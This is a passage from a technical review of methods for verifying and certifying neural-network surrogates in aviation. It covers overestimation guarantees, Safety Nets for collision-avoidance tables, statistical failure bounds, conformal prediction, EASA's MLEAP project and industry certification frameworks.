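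This is a good reason to test stability, but it does not justify every choice of perturbation. A failure is a real defect in the network if the limits come from sensor accuracy and the tolerance from the physics, but if every input can vary independently by an arbitrary 5%, engineers can only use a failure as a guide to where to look more closely. They can make the test more realistic by adding relations between inputs, for example by keeping the temperature within a certain distance of the standard value for the altitude. Marabou, the verifier that Kessler and colleagues used, accepts such relations if they are linear, but not every verifier can handle them.

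The objection is weakest for design surrogates, because an optimiser tends to find the inputs where the surrogate overestimates performance. Some optimisers follow the gradient, as PGD does.

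## Bounds on a model's error over its whole domain

A network can be provably stable and still make wrong predictions, like the earlier model that always predicts 5 degrees. In her work on retraining the Airbus stress networks, Ducoffe therefore distinguishes networks that are "stable but not accurate" from those that are both stable and accurate.

Stability is still useful for bounding the error. Let $f$ be the network, $y$ the true output, and $x_i$ a flight point where engineers have measured $y$. At a nearby input $x$,

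$$|f(x)-y(x)|\le |f(x)-f(x_i)|+|f(x_i)-y(x_i)|+|y(x_i)-y(x)|$$

Suppose a verifier proves that the network's output changes by at most 0.5 degrees between $x$ and a tested point, and the measured error at the tested point is 0.3 degrees. The error at $x$ is then at most 0.8 degrees plus the change in the true angle between the two points. Analysing the network cannot determine that change, so a bound on the error always needs an assumption about the reference. Researchers have assumed that the reference increases with its inputs, that it has a finite number of inputs to check, or that the test cases represent the conditions of use.

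### Surrogates that never underestimate

For both braking and take-off distance, the dangerous error is a prediction that is too short. In *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021) describe how to train a network whose predictions provably never fall below the reference values.

They assume that the reference never decreases when an input increases. Braking distance behaves this way for speed and weight, and engineers can reverse the sign of an input such as headwind, which shortens the distance. Time to climb does not qualify, because an aircraft climbs fastest at an intermediate speed. The method works like this:

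1. Engineers divide the domain into boxes, each covering a small range of every input.
2. They calculate the reference at the upper corner of each box, where it is highest.
3. They train a network to predict at least that value at the lower corner of the box. The network must itself be non-decreasing.
4. They check the trained network at every lower corner. If it falls short anywhere, they enlarge it and train again.

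Suppose one box covers speeds from 130 to 135 knots and weights from 60 to 62 tonnes, and the reference distance at the upper corner is 1,500 metres. The network must then predict at least 1,500 metres at 130 knots and 60 tonnes, even if the true distance there is only 1,350. For an aircraft at 132 knots and 61 tonnes, the network's prediction is at least its prediction at the lower corner, and the true distance is at most 1,500 metres. For a box with lower corner $a$ and upper corner $b$, the proof is a single chain:

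$$f(x)\ge f(a)\ge y(b)\ge y(x)$$

Gauffriau and colleagues call the pairs $(a, y(b))$ Majoring Points. Any non-decreasing function whose value at $a$ is at least $y(b)$ for every such pair overestimates the reference throughout the domain. The theorem therefore makes it possible to prove a claim about infinitely many inputs by checking finitely many.

They make the network non-decreasing by allowing only non-negative weights, as described earlier, and use a smooth S-shaped activation function to avoid the restriction to convex functions. The training penalty treats a shortfall more severely than an excess. If $t$ is the prediction minus the required value, the penalty is

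$$\ell(t)=\begin{cases}\alpha^+(t-\beta)^2 & \text{if } t\ge\beta\\ \alpha^-|t-\beta|^p & \text{if } t<\beta\end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ is a small safety margin. With $\alpha^+=1$, $\alpha^-=10$, $p=2$ and a margin of 5 metres, a prediction 15 metres too high costs 100, while one 5 metres too low costs 1,000. Gauffriau and colleagues prove that the best weights for a large enough network meet every requirement if the activation function is steep enough. Training may not find those weights, so the guarantee depends on the check in step 4.

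The method also works with a fixed data set if engineers replace the reference at the upper corner with the lowest recorded value among points at or above that corner. This would be risky on flight-test data, because if sensor noise makes one recorded distance 20 metres too short, the network may underestimate the true distance and still pass every check.

### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

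Gauffriau and colleagues tested the method on a six-input industrial simulation of a physical phenomenon on an aircraft. In flight, a system would compare the output with a threshold and launch an action only if doing so is safe. An overestimate makes the system act less often but never makes it act when that is unsafe.

| Network | RMSE | Test cases not underestimated | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
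| Ordinary | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
| Ordinary, trained on values raised by 300 | 302.6 | 100% | No |
| Non-decreasing, regular grid of boxes | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |
| Non-decreasing, boxes adapted to the data | 445.7 | Not reported | Yes |

The guarantee increased the RMSE 94-fold on the regular grid and 135-fold with adapted boxes. Gauffriau and colleagues consider the results acceptable for the application, but they don't give the output's unit or range, so readers cannot judge whether an error of 309 is large.

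Most of the loss comes from the size of the boxes. On average, the required value exceeded the true value at the lower corner by 262.7, so even a perfectly trained network would have had a large error. The grid had 150,000 points, which is only about seven levels for each of the six inputs. Doubling the number of levels would roughly halve the gap for a smooth reference but require 64 times as many simulation runs, or 9.6 million.

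The adaptive version uses fewer points because it splits boxes only where the reference changes quickly. In a test with two inputs, it cut the number of points from 22,500 to 14,898 or 3,315, depending on the accuracy setting. This helps if most inputs matter only in part of the domain. If the reference varies everywhere in all directions, the method remains impractical for more than a few inputs.

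### Shifting a surrogate by its worst observed error

Engineers can also train an ordinary network and add a constant to its predictions. Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta proposed probabilistic guarantees for this approach in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* (2020). A 2022 Airbus presentation cites their work alongside a public example of estimating a Cessna 172's landing distance. In the example, engineers sample the reference model, train a small network and check that it overestimates the reference on test data.

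*Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (2024) gives a theorem for choosing the constant. The paper needs a surrogate that underestimates, but the same argument works in reverse. Engineers run the reference on $n$ independent test cases, find the largest shortfall in the network's predictions, and add it to every future prediction. With confidence $1-\alpha$, the share of future cases that the shifted network still underestimates is at most

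$$\frac{C}{n}\ln\frac{n}{\alpha}$$

where $C$ is a constant below 6. For 75,000 test cases and 95% confidence, the limit is about 0.11%. If the largest shortfall in Gauffriau and colleagues' data had been 30, this method would have added only 30 to each prediction instead of 300. In return, engineers would have to accept that up to 0.11% of predictions might be too low, by an unknown amount.

Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 86,000 reference runs. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* describes that number as probably still too high for industry. Its tests with neural networks used a toy problem and networks with two to four units per layer.

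### Safety Nets: checking every entry in a table

If the reference has a finite number of inputs, engineers don't need to assume anything about its shape. They can run the network on every input, compare the results with the reference, and store the correct answer wherever the two differ. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, by researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), applies this method to collision avoidance.

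The reference is a table that scores each possible advisory, such as a left turn or a climb, for every combination of distance, direction, closing time and similar quantities. The system issues the advisory with the highest score. Full tables for the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems need at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. A neural network can store most of this information in less space, but it introduces errors.

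A Safety Net combines the network with a list of those mistakes. In operation, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and looks for that point in the list. If the point is there, the system issues the stored advisory; otherwise it runs the network. The result agrees with the original table at every grid point, even if the network is poor, although a worse network requires a longer list.

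The researchers built Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems that issue horizontal and vertical advisories.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points where the networks were right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections (calculated from the rows above) | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
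| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |

They chose these networks after trying different activation functions, depths and widths, training each combination five times. Three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. Training the networks to pick the winning advisory, rather than reproduce all the scores, cut the typical number of corrections at least tenfold, particularly in small networks. On an ordinary processor, a complete Safety Net takes 20 to 46 microseconds to produce a result, and the system needs one result per second.

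The researchers used the whole table for training, validation and testing. Overfitting does no harm here because there are no unseen inputs, although reusing the data this way would invalidate an ordinary test. The researchers argue that the method meets EASA's objective on generalisation bounds because the error on the grid is zero by construction.

The guarantee is sound, but the experiment does not demonstrate the saving in memory. The researchers compare their results with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS X, although HCAS and VCAS are far smaller. A plain table that stores the winning advisory in one byte per grid point would take about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, in each case less than the Safety Net. A more compact list of corrections would reduce the VCAS Safety Net from 223 MiB to an estimated 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain table. The researchers caution that a full-scale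 system would be larger, with up to about 1.2 billion states for each part of the table.

### What happens between the grid points

The zero-error guarantee applies only at the grid points. VCAS has grid points at altitude differences of 4,000 and 5,000 feet, for example, so a Safety Net treats an aircraft 4,400 feet above as if it were 4,000 feet above. The original tables interpolate the scores between grid points, so the two systems may issue different advisories there. According to the DLR paper, an earlier Safety Net came with a proof of agreement over continuous boxes, but only for a single closing time and fixed aircraft speeds. The researchers leave such a proof for their own version to future work.

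The same problem arises for a continuous performance model. The take-off application described earlier has a reference distance for each of 100 million combinations of weight, altitude, temperature, wind and runway slope. Engineers could store the correct distance wherever the network's error exceeds the tolerance. If that happened at 1% of the points, the million corrections would take 24 MB at 24 bytes each, which fits easily on a tablet.

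Bounding the error between grid points requires knowing how quickly both the network and the reference can change. Suppose the grid weights are 0.4 tonnes apart, so that every weight is within 0.2 tonnes of a grid point. If the predicted and true distances each change by at most 50 metres per tonne, the error at any weight can exceed the error at the nearest grid point by at most 20 metres, plus contributions from the other four inputs. Local verification can bound the network's slope, but the bound for the reference has to come from physics or from a rule in the flight manual for interpolating between published values.

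If neither limit is available but both functions are non-decreasing, engineers can use the corner argument from the braking example.

### What a test without failures proves

When engineers cannot check every input, they can estimate how often a model fails. They first define a failure, for example an error of more than 1 degree in angle of attack. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability that $n$ independent test cases contain no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

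$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If no failures occurred at the 1,338 angle-of-attack points in the Bombardier study, that would show, at best, that the failure rate is below 0.22%, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. For the 90 anti-icing points, the limit would be 3.3%.

These figures assume that engineers keep every point for testing, which leaves none for training. If they test on a tenth of the data, the limits rise to 2.2% with 134 test points and 28% with 9. Rotating the held-out portion uses every point for testing once, but it tests ten different networks, so the bound does not strictly apply to the final network. A single failure among $n$ test cases raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

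The bound also gives a better result for the shifted surrogate. More than a share $p$ of future cases can exceed the largest observed shortfall only if all $n$ test cases fell outside the worst share $p$, which again has probability $(1-p)^n$. Engineers would need about 3,000 reference runs, rather than 86,000, to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

All of this assumes that the test cases are drawn independently and from the conditions of operational use. Flight-test points meet neither requirement. Points from the same flight share weather, instrument errors and aircraft condition, so the model tends to be right or wrong on all of them together. If the 1,338 points came from 60 flights and the errors within each flight were nearly identical, the limit would be closer to 5% than 0.22%. Test crews also fly some conditions far more often than airline crews do.

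Even with perfect sampling, a low failure rate can hide a condition in which the model always fails. If that condition makes up 0.2% of operations, a test of 1,338 random cases has about a 7% chance of missing it.

### Conformal prediction intervals

A failure rate describes the model as a whole, but an engineer who uses a single prediction also wants to know how far off it may be. Conformal prediction provides an interval around each prediction without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. In its simplest form, engineers set aside $n$ calibration cases that played no part in training, calculate the absolute error on each, and sort the errors. For 95% coverage, they take the error with rank

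$$k=\lceil 0.95\,(n+1)\rceil$$

and add and subtract it from every new prediction. The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 99 calibration cases, $k$ is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 1.1 degrees, a prediction of 6.0 degrees gets an interval from 4.9 to 7.1 degrees.

This works if all 100 errors come from the same distribution, because the new case's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. With only nine calibration cases, $k$ would be 10, which is more than the number of errors available. A 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration cases, so a tenth of the anti-icing data would not be enough.

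The 95% is an average over all conditions. The intervals could contain the true value 99% of the time in the most common 95% of flights and only 19% of the time in the rest. An engineer who needs reliable intervals for heavy, slow flight has to calibrate them on enough cases from those conditions.

A distribution shift invalidates the ranking argument. If the aircraft flies in conditions where the model's errors are larger than in the calibration set, the new error is more likely to rank near the top, and the interval will contain the true value less often. This happened on the extreme cases in the glider-wing experiment described earlier.

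Engineers can allow for a shift of known size. If the old and new conditions differ so little that the probability of any event changes by at most 3 percentage points, intervals built for 98% coverage will still achieve 95%. The 3-point limit is hard to justify without data from the new conditions. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) deals with this problem for surrogates that predict a system's path over time. It scores each predicted path by its largest weighted error, so a single guarantee covers all time steps. This would suit a model that has to reproduce a whole manoeuvre.

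### Statistical certificates

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a formal approval procedure based on statistical bounds. An authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs. The developer then samples the model and calculates an upper limit on its failure rate. The model passes if this limit is no higher than the acceptable probability.

The calculation uses two existing tools for classifiers. RoMA makes many random changes to an input, fits a normal distribution to the model's scores for the wrong answers, and uses the tail of that distribution to estimate how often the model would fail. gRoMA averages these estimates over many inputs and adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which was also used for the simple generalisation bound given earlier. On small collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the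 exact values and took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. An engineer could adapt this method to a regressor by counting predictions outside a tolerance.

Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a car's emergency braking system and a limit of one failure per billion hours, taken from aviation, but they report no measurements. Meeting such a limit through Hoeffding's inequality with 99% confidence would take about $2.3\times10^{18}$ sampled inputs, or over 70,000 years at a million inputs per second. The zero-failure bound would need 4.6 billion independent cases, which is feasible for a fast simulation but not for flight tests. Levy and Perl also compare a failure rate per input with a limit per hour, although a system making one prediction per second makes 3,600 in an hour.

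RoMA estimates very small probabilities by extrapolating a normal distribution, but a few thousand samples cannot confirm that the errors follow that distribution so far into the tail. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method depends on the assumption of normality and does not cover out-of-distribution inputs, and that industry has not yet adopted the tools. The procedure is more convincing for a modest requirement, such as one failure in 10,000 predictions, than for the stricter one in their example.

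### Predicting the fatigue life of a wing

*A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez et al., 2025) applies statistical validation to an aircraft regressor. Researchers at the Technical University of Madrid and Airbus Defence & Space used the regressor to predict how many flights a part of a military aircraft's wing can make before a detectable crack starts. Engineers normally calculate this with lengthy simulations of airflow and structure.

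The pipeline has three stages:

1. A network predicts the stresses at each wing location from flight conditions such as speed, altitude and fuel weight. A simple formula does this for taxiing.
2. Two networks predict the damage per flight. One covers the large change in stress between ground and flight, and the other covers gusts and manoeuvres.
3. A standard formula called Miner's rule adds the damage and converts it into a life. If the two sources use up 0.00003 and 0.00002 of the part's life per flight, the part lasts 20,000 flights.

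The data cover 38 wing locations, seven types of mission and four levels of stress concentration around features such as holes. For each location, Ladrón and colleagues used five missions for training, one for validation and one for testing. The table shows the relative errors in the predicted life.

| | All test cases | Lives of 1,000 to 1,000,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 11.37% | 3.99% |
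| Median error | 3.60% | 2.88% |
| Largest error | 424.89% | 17.65% |

The largest errors occurred for parts that last over a million flights. Ladrón and colleagues consider these errors harmless because no aircraft flies that often. This is reasonable as long as the pipeline does not predict a very long life for a short-lived part, and it did not do so in the test.

Ladrón and colleagues also calculated an interval with a method resembling conformal prediction. About 95% of the relative errors on the validation set were below 13.5%, as were 95.24% of those on the test set. The confidence interval for that test coverage, based on 80 successes in 84 cases, is 88% to 99%. The validation set had already been used to tune the networks, so the 13.5% may be slightly too low. The test cases are also not independent, because up to four share a location and mission and differ only in stress concentration.

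The team tested whether the training and test data were similar enough for a fair evaluation. Of 121 test cases, three were suspiciously close to the training data, with a mean error of 0.76%, and eight were isolated, with a mean error of 10.21%. Many studies omit this useful check. But most missions in the test set also appear in the training set for other wing locations, so the test does not show how the pipeline would perform on a new type of mission or another aircraft.

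The pipeline is not designed to be conservative. It treats overestimating a life by 10% the same as underestimating it by 10%, although only the overestimate is dangerous. Ladrón and colleagues suggest penalising overestimates more heavily in future work, as Gauffriau and colleagues did for underestimates. The reference lives come from the conventional calculation, not from observed cracks.

### Conservative predictions of fuel-tank flammability

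To limit the risk of an explosion, manufacturers seeking certification already simulate over 10,000 flights and submit a calculation of how much of the time the vapour in the fuel tanks could ignite. In *Towards Trustworthy Surrogate Models for Augmenting Certification*, Heidari, Werthen-Brabants and colleagues at Ghent University and Boeing trained networks on 12,000 simulated flights to predict tank temperatures and oxygen levels, and then classified each minute as flammable or not.

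Their best model, an ensemble of networks, classified 99.973% of minutes correctly. Their other figures imply that only about 0.7% of minutes are flammable, so a model that called every minute safe would be right 99.3% of the time. More informatively, the ensemble found 98.6% of the flammable minutes, and 97.5% of the minutes it flagged were flammable. Its false alarms slightly outnumbered its misses, so it would overestimate total flammable time by about 1%, whereas an earlier model would have underestimated it by 0.3%.

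Heidari and colleagues consider conservative predictions essential for approval. They propose obtaining them simply by widening the temperature range that counts as flammable and lowering the oxygen limit, but do not report how different margins would change the results. The ensemble's uncertainty intervals were occasionally too narrow, so these margins would need calibration. When the team left maintenance flights out of training, the ensemble's members disagreed noticeably more on those flights, which suggests that engineers could use this disagreement to detect unusual profiles.

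### Whether "certifiable" means accepted by an authority

None of these papers reports that an authority has accepted the model or agreed a means of compliance for it. When researchers call a model "certifiable", they mean it has a property they expect an authority to want.

For Ladrón and colleagues, that property is statistical validation. Their conclusion is more modest than their title. It describes the pipeline as consistent with efforts to create certifiable tools and as a complement to conventional analysis. Engineers could use the pipeline to find the parts with the shortest lives, then confirm those lives with the usual simulations. To replace the simulations in a compliance report, they would need evidence from new missions and a justified margin against overestimates.

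The DLR researchers go further and claim that even their worst network "remains certifiable", because the stored corrections remove every error on the grid. They say that EASA requires correct output at every grid point, but EASA's objectives set no such threshold, and the researchers made the mapping to those objectives themselves. EASA also does not yet accept machine learning in functions at the two highest assurance levels, and the researchers say that a wrong advisory could be catastrophic. Their argument is still the easiest of these arguments for an authority to check, because it does not require trust in the network. For performance models, it would work best where an approved table already exists, as one does for take-off distances.

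The overestimation theorem gives almost as strong an argument if the manufacturer can justify assuming that the reference is non-decreasing. As with any surrogate, the manufacturer must also show that the reference represents the aircraft accurately.

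## What reviews, research programmes and approval cases conclude

Researchers who propose a test method usually judge it on their own models. Between 2020 and 2024, four groups examined more broadly what such methods could contribute to certification. Their members came mostly from companies with an interest in getting machine learning approved, and most of their examples involve images rather than performance data.

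### EASA's MLEAP project

EASA commissioned the EU-funded MLEAP project to find practical ways to meet EASA's learning assurance objectives. The project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 on a budget of about €1.46 million, according to EASA's summary, *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*. Airbus Protect, an Airbus subsidiary, did the work with LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, and the software company Numalis. The final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), gives the contractors' opinion and does not commit EASA. Numalis has a commercial interest in the results because it makes Saimple, the program used for the formal proofs described below.

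The consortium worked on three aviation applications. One network transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions, and another finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. The third application replaces the look-up tables of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, with neural networks. It is the closest to a performance model because its inputs are a few physical quantities, such as speed and distance.

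The table shows how suitable the consortium considered three kinds of method before running its experiments.

| What the developer must show | Field trials and expert judgement | Statistical tests | Formal proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the learning algorithm | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
| Stability of the trained model | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
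| Robustness in corner cases | Only for specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | In combination with statistical tests |
| Feasibility for large models | Needs people | By sampling | Only locally |

In the experiments, far fewer proofs succeeded when the permitted change grew from one brightness step to two. The consortium tried to prove that a crater-recognition network's answer for each of 1,312 images would stay the same if every pixel changed slightly. When brightness could change by one step out of 255, the consortium proved this for 1,129 images with a coarse approximation method and 1,212 with a more precise one. With two steps, the numbers fell to 72 and 157. The network's answers for the remaining images may be unstable, or the approximations may be too loose to prove them stable.

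Results were better for more realistic disturbances, such as the bright streaks that gamma radiation can leave on a camera image. Saimple proved about half of the images stable even when the pixels along a streak could take any brightness, because a streak affects few pixels. Engineers who test a performance network could similarly leave out combinations of inputs that never occur, which would make the test more relevant and the proof easier.

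The damage-detection network shows that a stable output can still be wrong. Saimple checked 105 of the network's detections in 48 photographs and found all of them stable under small changes around the damage, although 44 were wrong. Larger changes gave no meaningful results because Saimple's approximations became too loose for a network with 21 million weights. The angle-of-attack network in the Bombardier study is almost 2,000 times smaller.

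To test a learning algorithm's stability, the consortium retrained a heart-rhythm classifier with one recording removed from the training data. Its accuracy on the test set varied by around 10% in either direction. The consortium took this as a sign of sensitivity to the data, but networks trained on identical data can also differ if their random starting weights differ. An engineer who runs this test on a regressor should first retrain it several times on the full data to measure how much its results vary by chance.

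The same test was impractical for large speech models. The consortium estimated that training one on its server's ordinary processors would take 2,000 days, and warned that an auditor might need access to the applicant's own computers. Performance networks rarely have this problem because engineers can usually retrain them on a single computer.

In the summary published by EASA, the consortium concludes that current methods can mostly verify only local properties, though some global verification is possible for models with few enough inputs. A performance network with four inputs may well be one of these. The consortium also found that generalisation bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. It recommends combining methods, because statistical tests can cover more of the domain while proofs give stronger results for small parts of it.

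The consortium considers EASA's stability and robustness objectives applicable in practice. Its experiments support this best for the stability of a trained model. For the speech application, it called the objective on learning algorithms "almost impossible without a powerful infrastructure". EASA used early findings in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper and expected the final ones to support its rulemaking, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, its news item announcing the final report.

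### Industry assessments from 2020 to 2023

*AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) is the oldest assessment and deals most directly with regressors. It reports on a project of the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, a research body at Texas A&M University. Staff from ten organisations took part, including Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA.

Redman and colleagues point out that a regressor can be robust throughout its domain because its output can change gradually, whereas a classifier's answer has to switch somewhere. They call training a robust regressor "conceptually trivial", since the developer only has to limit how steeply the output can change. This is harder in practice for a performance model, because a single limit on the slope cannot suit both slow and fast flight. They recognise that a regressor also needs to respond strongly enough, and that choosing the limit requires knowledge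 of the application.

They were more cautious about certification. They thought machine learning might work well in advisory functions, but that safety-critical systems needed more research before anyone could assure their robustness. They saw the least risk in using machine learning as a design aid, where engineers verify the resulting design by conventional means. Most early design work with surrogates is of this kind.

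Some of their reasons for caution have since weakened. In 2020 they described the verifier Reluplex as limited to small networks, such as one for ACAS Xu with 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons. By 2024, Ducoffe and colleagues could determine within minutes whether the Airbus stress networks, which have far more inputs, were locally stable. Aviation also had no guidance for machine learning in 2020. EASA now has detailed objectives, and the industry standard ED-324 is in draft.

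Redman and colleagues' warning about redundancy still applies. Aircraft often run the same software on several computers in case one fails. If the software is a faulty network, every copy makes the same wrong prediction. The team therefore suggests pairing a network with a conventional monitor, but adds that engineers must show the backup is good enough in every situation where it may have to take over.

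In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues at Airbus and the University of Toulouse surveyed the gaps between machine learning and existing software standards. The main gaps they identified were the difficulty of specifying what a model should do, the missing link between requirements and learned weights, and the possibility of unintended behaviour. AIR6988 listed similar concerns the same year. Vidot and colleagues placed adversarial robustness "at the heart of the certification process", but said it only partly demonstrates that a model performs its intended function.

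They expected new standards and means of compliance to be enough for models that stop learning before entering service, without changes to the regulations themselves. EASA has since begun to draft AI-specific requirements, partly in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, so this expectation may not hold in Europe.

The most practical proposal is *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), by Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, who all worked at Xwing. The company was seeking FAA approval for an autonomous cargo aircraft, so it stood to benefit from a workable approval route. The paper's main example is a network that detects other aircraft in camera images.

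They want a separate certification data set, ideally collected by an independent party and at least on separate flights. For an angle-of-attack model, this would mean setting aside whole flights instead of random points, because points from the same flight are not independent. They also want error limits for particular situations as well as an overall score. For example, a developer could set a tighter limit for slow flight with the flaps extended than for cruise.

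Gariel and colleagues doubted that formal verification was ready for certification, because verifiers could not handle the large networks used for images and nobody could precisely define a property such as "works in any weather". These objections are much weaker for a performance model. Its network is small, and its inputs are physical quantities, so a property can be stated precisely, such as "one extra knot of speed changes the angle of attack by at most 0.5 degrees".

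### What robustness tests add

Ben Braiek and colleagues argued for robustness tests mainly because such tests reveal faults that an average error hides. In an independent example from MLEAP, the heart-rhythm classifier recognised one type of rhythm correctly almost 80% of the time, but Saimple rated more than two-thirds of the recordings of that type as unstable under the larger of two disturbances. Saimple's approximations may have made some stable cases look unstable. Several of the recordings rated unstable turned out to be mislabelled. A similar check on flight data might reveal a test point with a wrongly recorded flap setting.

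Finding faults helps the developer, but a certification authority also needs to know what it means when the tests find none. Developers can provide part of the answer by inserting known faults and reporting how many the tests detect, as Li and colleagues did with flow surrogates. If the tests detect only four out of ten inserted faults, a test that finds no faults is weak evidence that the model has none.

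Robustness tests can also turn expert knowledge into requirements that a program can check. Redman and colleagues warn that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification, because it may not represent all possible inputs. They mention tests of self-driving cars in which researchers required that the steering angle not change significantly with the weather, without specifying the correct angle. Bombardier's sensitivity rules work in much the same way.

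Such rules suit performance models particularly well because physics predicts how speed and weight affect the output, whereas no comparable theory describes every possible picture of a runway. The rules are still far from a full specification, because they leave most combinations of input changes uncovered and can be wrong.

Another argument is that these tests continue established engineering practice. Bombardier's engineers saw the automated search as a larger version of the checks they already make, and Gariel and colleagues present their framework as an extension of existing development standards. This should make the evidence easier for authorities to understand. But established practice also includes critical point analysis, which finds the conditions that are hardest for the aircraft. These may differ from the conditions that are hardest for the network, which a search for violations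 finds, so the manufacturer needs both methods.

### Objections and replies

The most fundamental objection is that a finite number of tests cannot cover a continuous domain. Gariel and colleagues accept that the input space is too large to test completely and rely on statistics instead. Redman and colleagues cite Butler and Finelli's 1993 argument that testing alone cannot practically provide the confidence needed for safety-critical software.

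A common reply is that authorities also approve conventional software after a finite number of tests. A function with four 16-bit inputs has about $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible input combinations, which would take about 585,000 years to test at a million per second. Authorities also don't ask for a measured failure rate. Redman and colleagues explain that safety assessments treat software qualitatively, on the assumption that a sufficiently rigorous development process prevents dangerous design errors.

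This reply is incomplete, because engineers review the requirements and the code as well as running tests. Suppose a conventional program calculates a lift coefficient by dividing weight by the square of speed and multiplying by a constant for air density and wing area. A reviewer can see that the same formula applies at every speed, so correct results at 120 and 200 knots are good evidence for 150. In a neural network, different neurons may switch on between those speeds, and a reviewer cannot tell from the weights whether the output jumps, so passing the same two tests is much weaker evidence.

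Formal verification can supply some of this missing evidence. The objection remains strong for a model built from flight-test data, because a proof about the network cannot show how the aircraft behaves in conditions where it has not been flown.

Critics also point out that there are no agreed pass thresholds. Redman and colleagues found no useful guidance on the size of input changes in the two training methods they examined, and EASA leaves the acceptable levels to the applicant. However, the right threshold depends on the application, and for a performance model it can be based on sensor accuracy and physics. The authority could then review the reasons for each threshold before testing starts. This approach would work less well for images, where a change of one brightness step has no obvious operational meaning.

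Test results also depend on the search method. In the Bombardier experiment, reporting only the random search, and not the swarm search, would have made the networks look much better. An authority could ask a manufacturer for the search method, the number of candidates and the results of at least one alternative method, although a better search might find more.

Proofs also depend on the method, as the crater experiment shows. But an imprecise verifier is less dangerous than a weak search, because it leaves the case undecided instead of letting the network appear to pass.

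The last major objection is that passing tests does not explain why a model is right. Vidot and colleagues argue that designers, authorities, pilots and accident investigators may each need an explanation, particularly for safety-critical functions. The MLEAP consortium experimented with ways to identify which parts of an input influence the output. In the speech network, each output word depended on parts of the recording where nobody was saying that word, and the consortium could not yet interpret this properly.

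Authorities accept some models without examining their internal workings, such as the flight models in training simulators, although Part 60 requires accepted aeronautical principles when predictions serve as reference data. How much explanation a regressor needs therefore depends on its use. If a take-off application gives a distance that is too short, an investigator can compare it with the flight manual without understanding the network's weights. That comparison would be impossible if the network were the only source of the distance.

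When a network has only a few inputs, engineers can also plot much of its response, for example the predicted angle of attack against speed at several weights for each flap setting. Specialists can tell from these plots whether the behaviour is reasonable, but not why the network learned it.

### Approval cases

None of the studies discussed so far describes an authority approving a learned regressor as a source of performance data, as part of a compliance analysis, in a qualified simulator or on board an aircraft. Such approvals may still exist, because manufacturers and authorities often settle technical questions in unpublished documents. The FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on a means of compliance for its cruise-altitude network comes close, but it settles only what evidence Collins must provide before the network can be approved.

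In another related case, researchers at Stanford University and Xwing said in 2023 that they were using a new statistical method to supplement the FAA certification process for the machine learning components of an autonomous cargo aircraft. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the method on a network that finds runways in camera images. Co-author Maxime Gariel, who was Xwing's chief technology officer, also co-wrote the company's certification framework, so the two papers are not independent support for the approach.

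The method estimates how often a system fails when each test is slow or expensive. For the runway detector, it works like this:

1. Engineers choose a glide slope angle and a distance to the runway. A simulator draws what the camera would see, and the detector either finds the runway or misses it.
2. A program fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. It predicts the probability of a miss for every other combination of angle and distance.
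3. The program chooses new combinations to test. Some are where the prediction is most uncertain, some are on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and some are inside a predicted failure region. It favours combinations that are common in real approaches.
4. After enough rounds, the program uses the Gaussian process to estimate the overall probability of failure.

To find the boundary in step 3, the program searches for high values of $\hat f(1-\hat f)$, where $\hat f$ is the predicted probability of failure. This product is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely, but only 0.09 when the predicted probability is 10% or 90%.

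The final estimate uses importance sampling, which samples likely failures more often than they occur in service and then corrects for this:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\hat g(x_i)}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $\hat g$ is 1 if the Gaussian process predicts a failure and 0 otherwise, $p$ describes how often each condition occurs in service, and $q$ describes how often the program samples it. If a condition makes up 0.1% of real approaches but 10% of the samples, each of its samples has a weight of 0.01.

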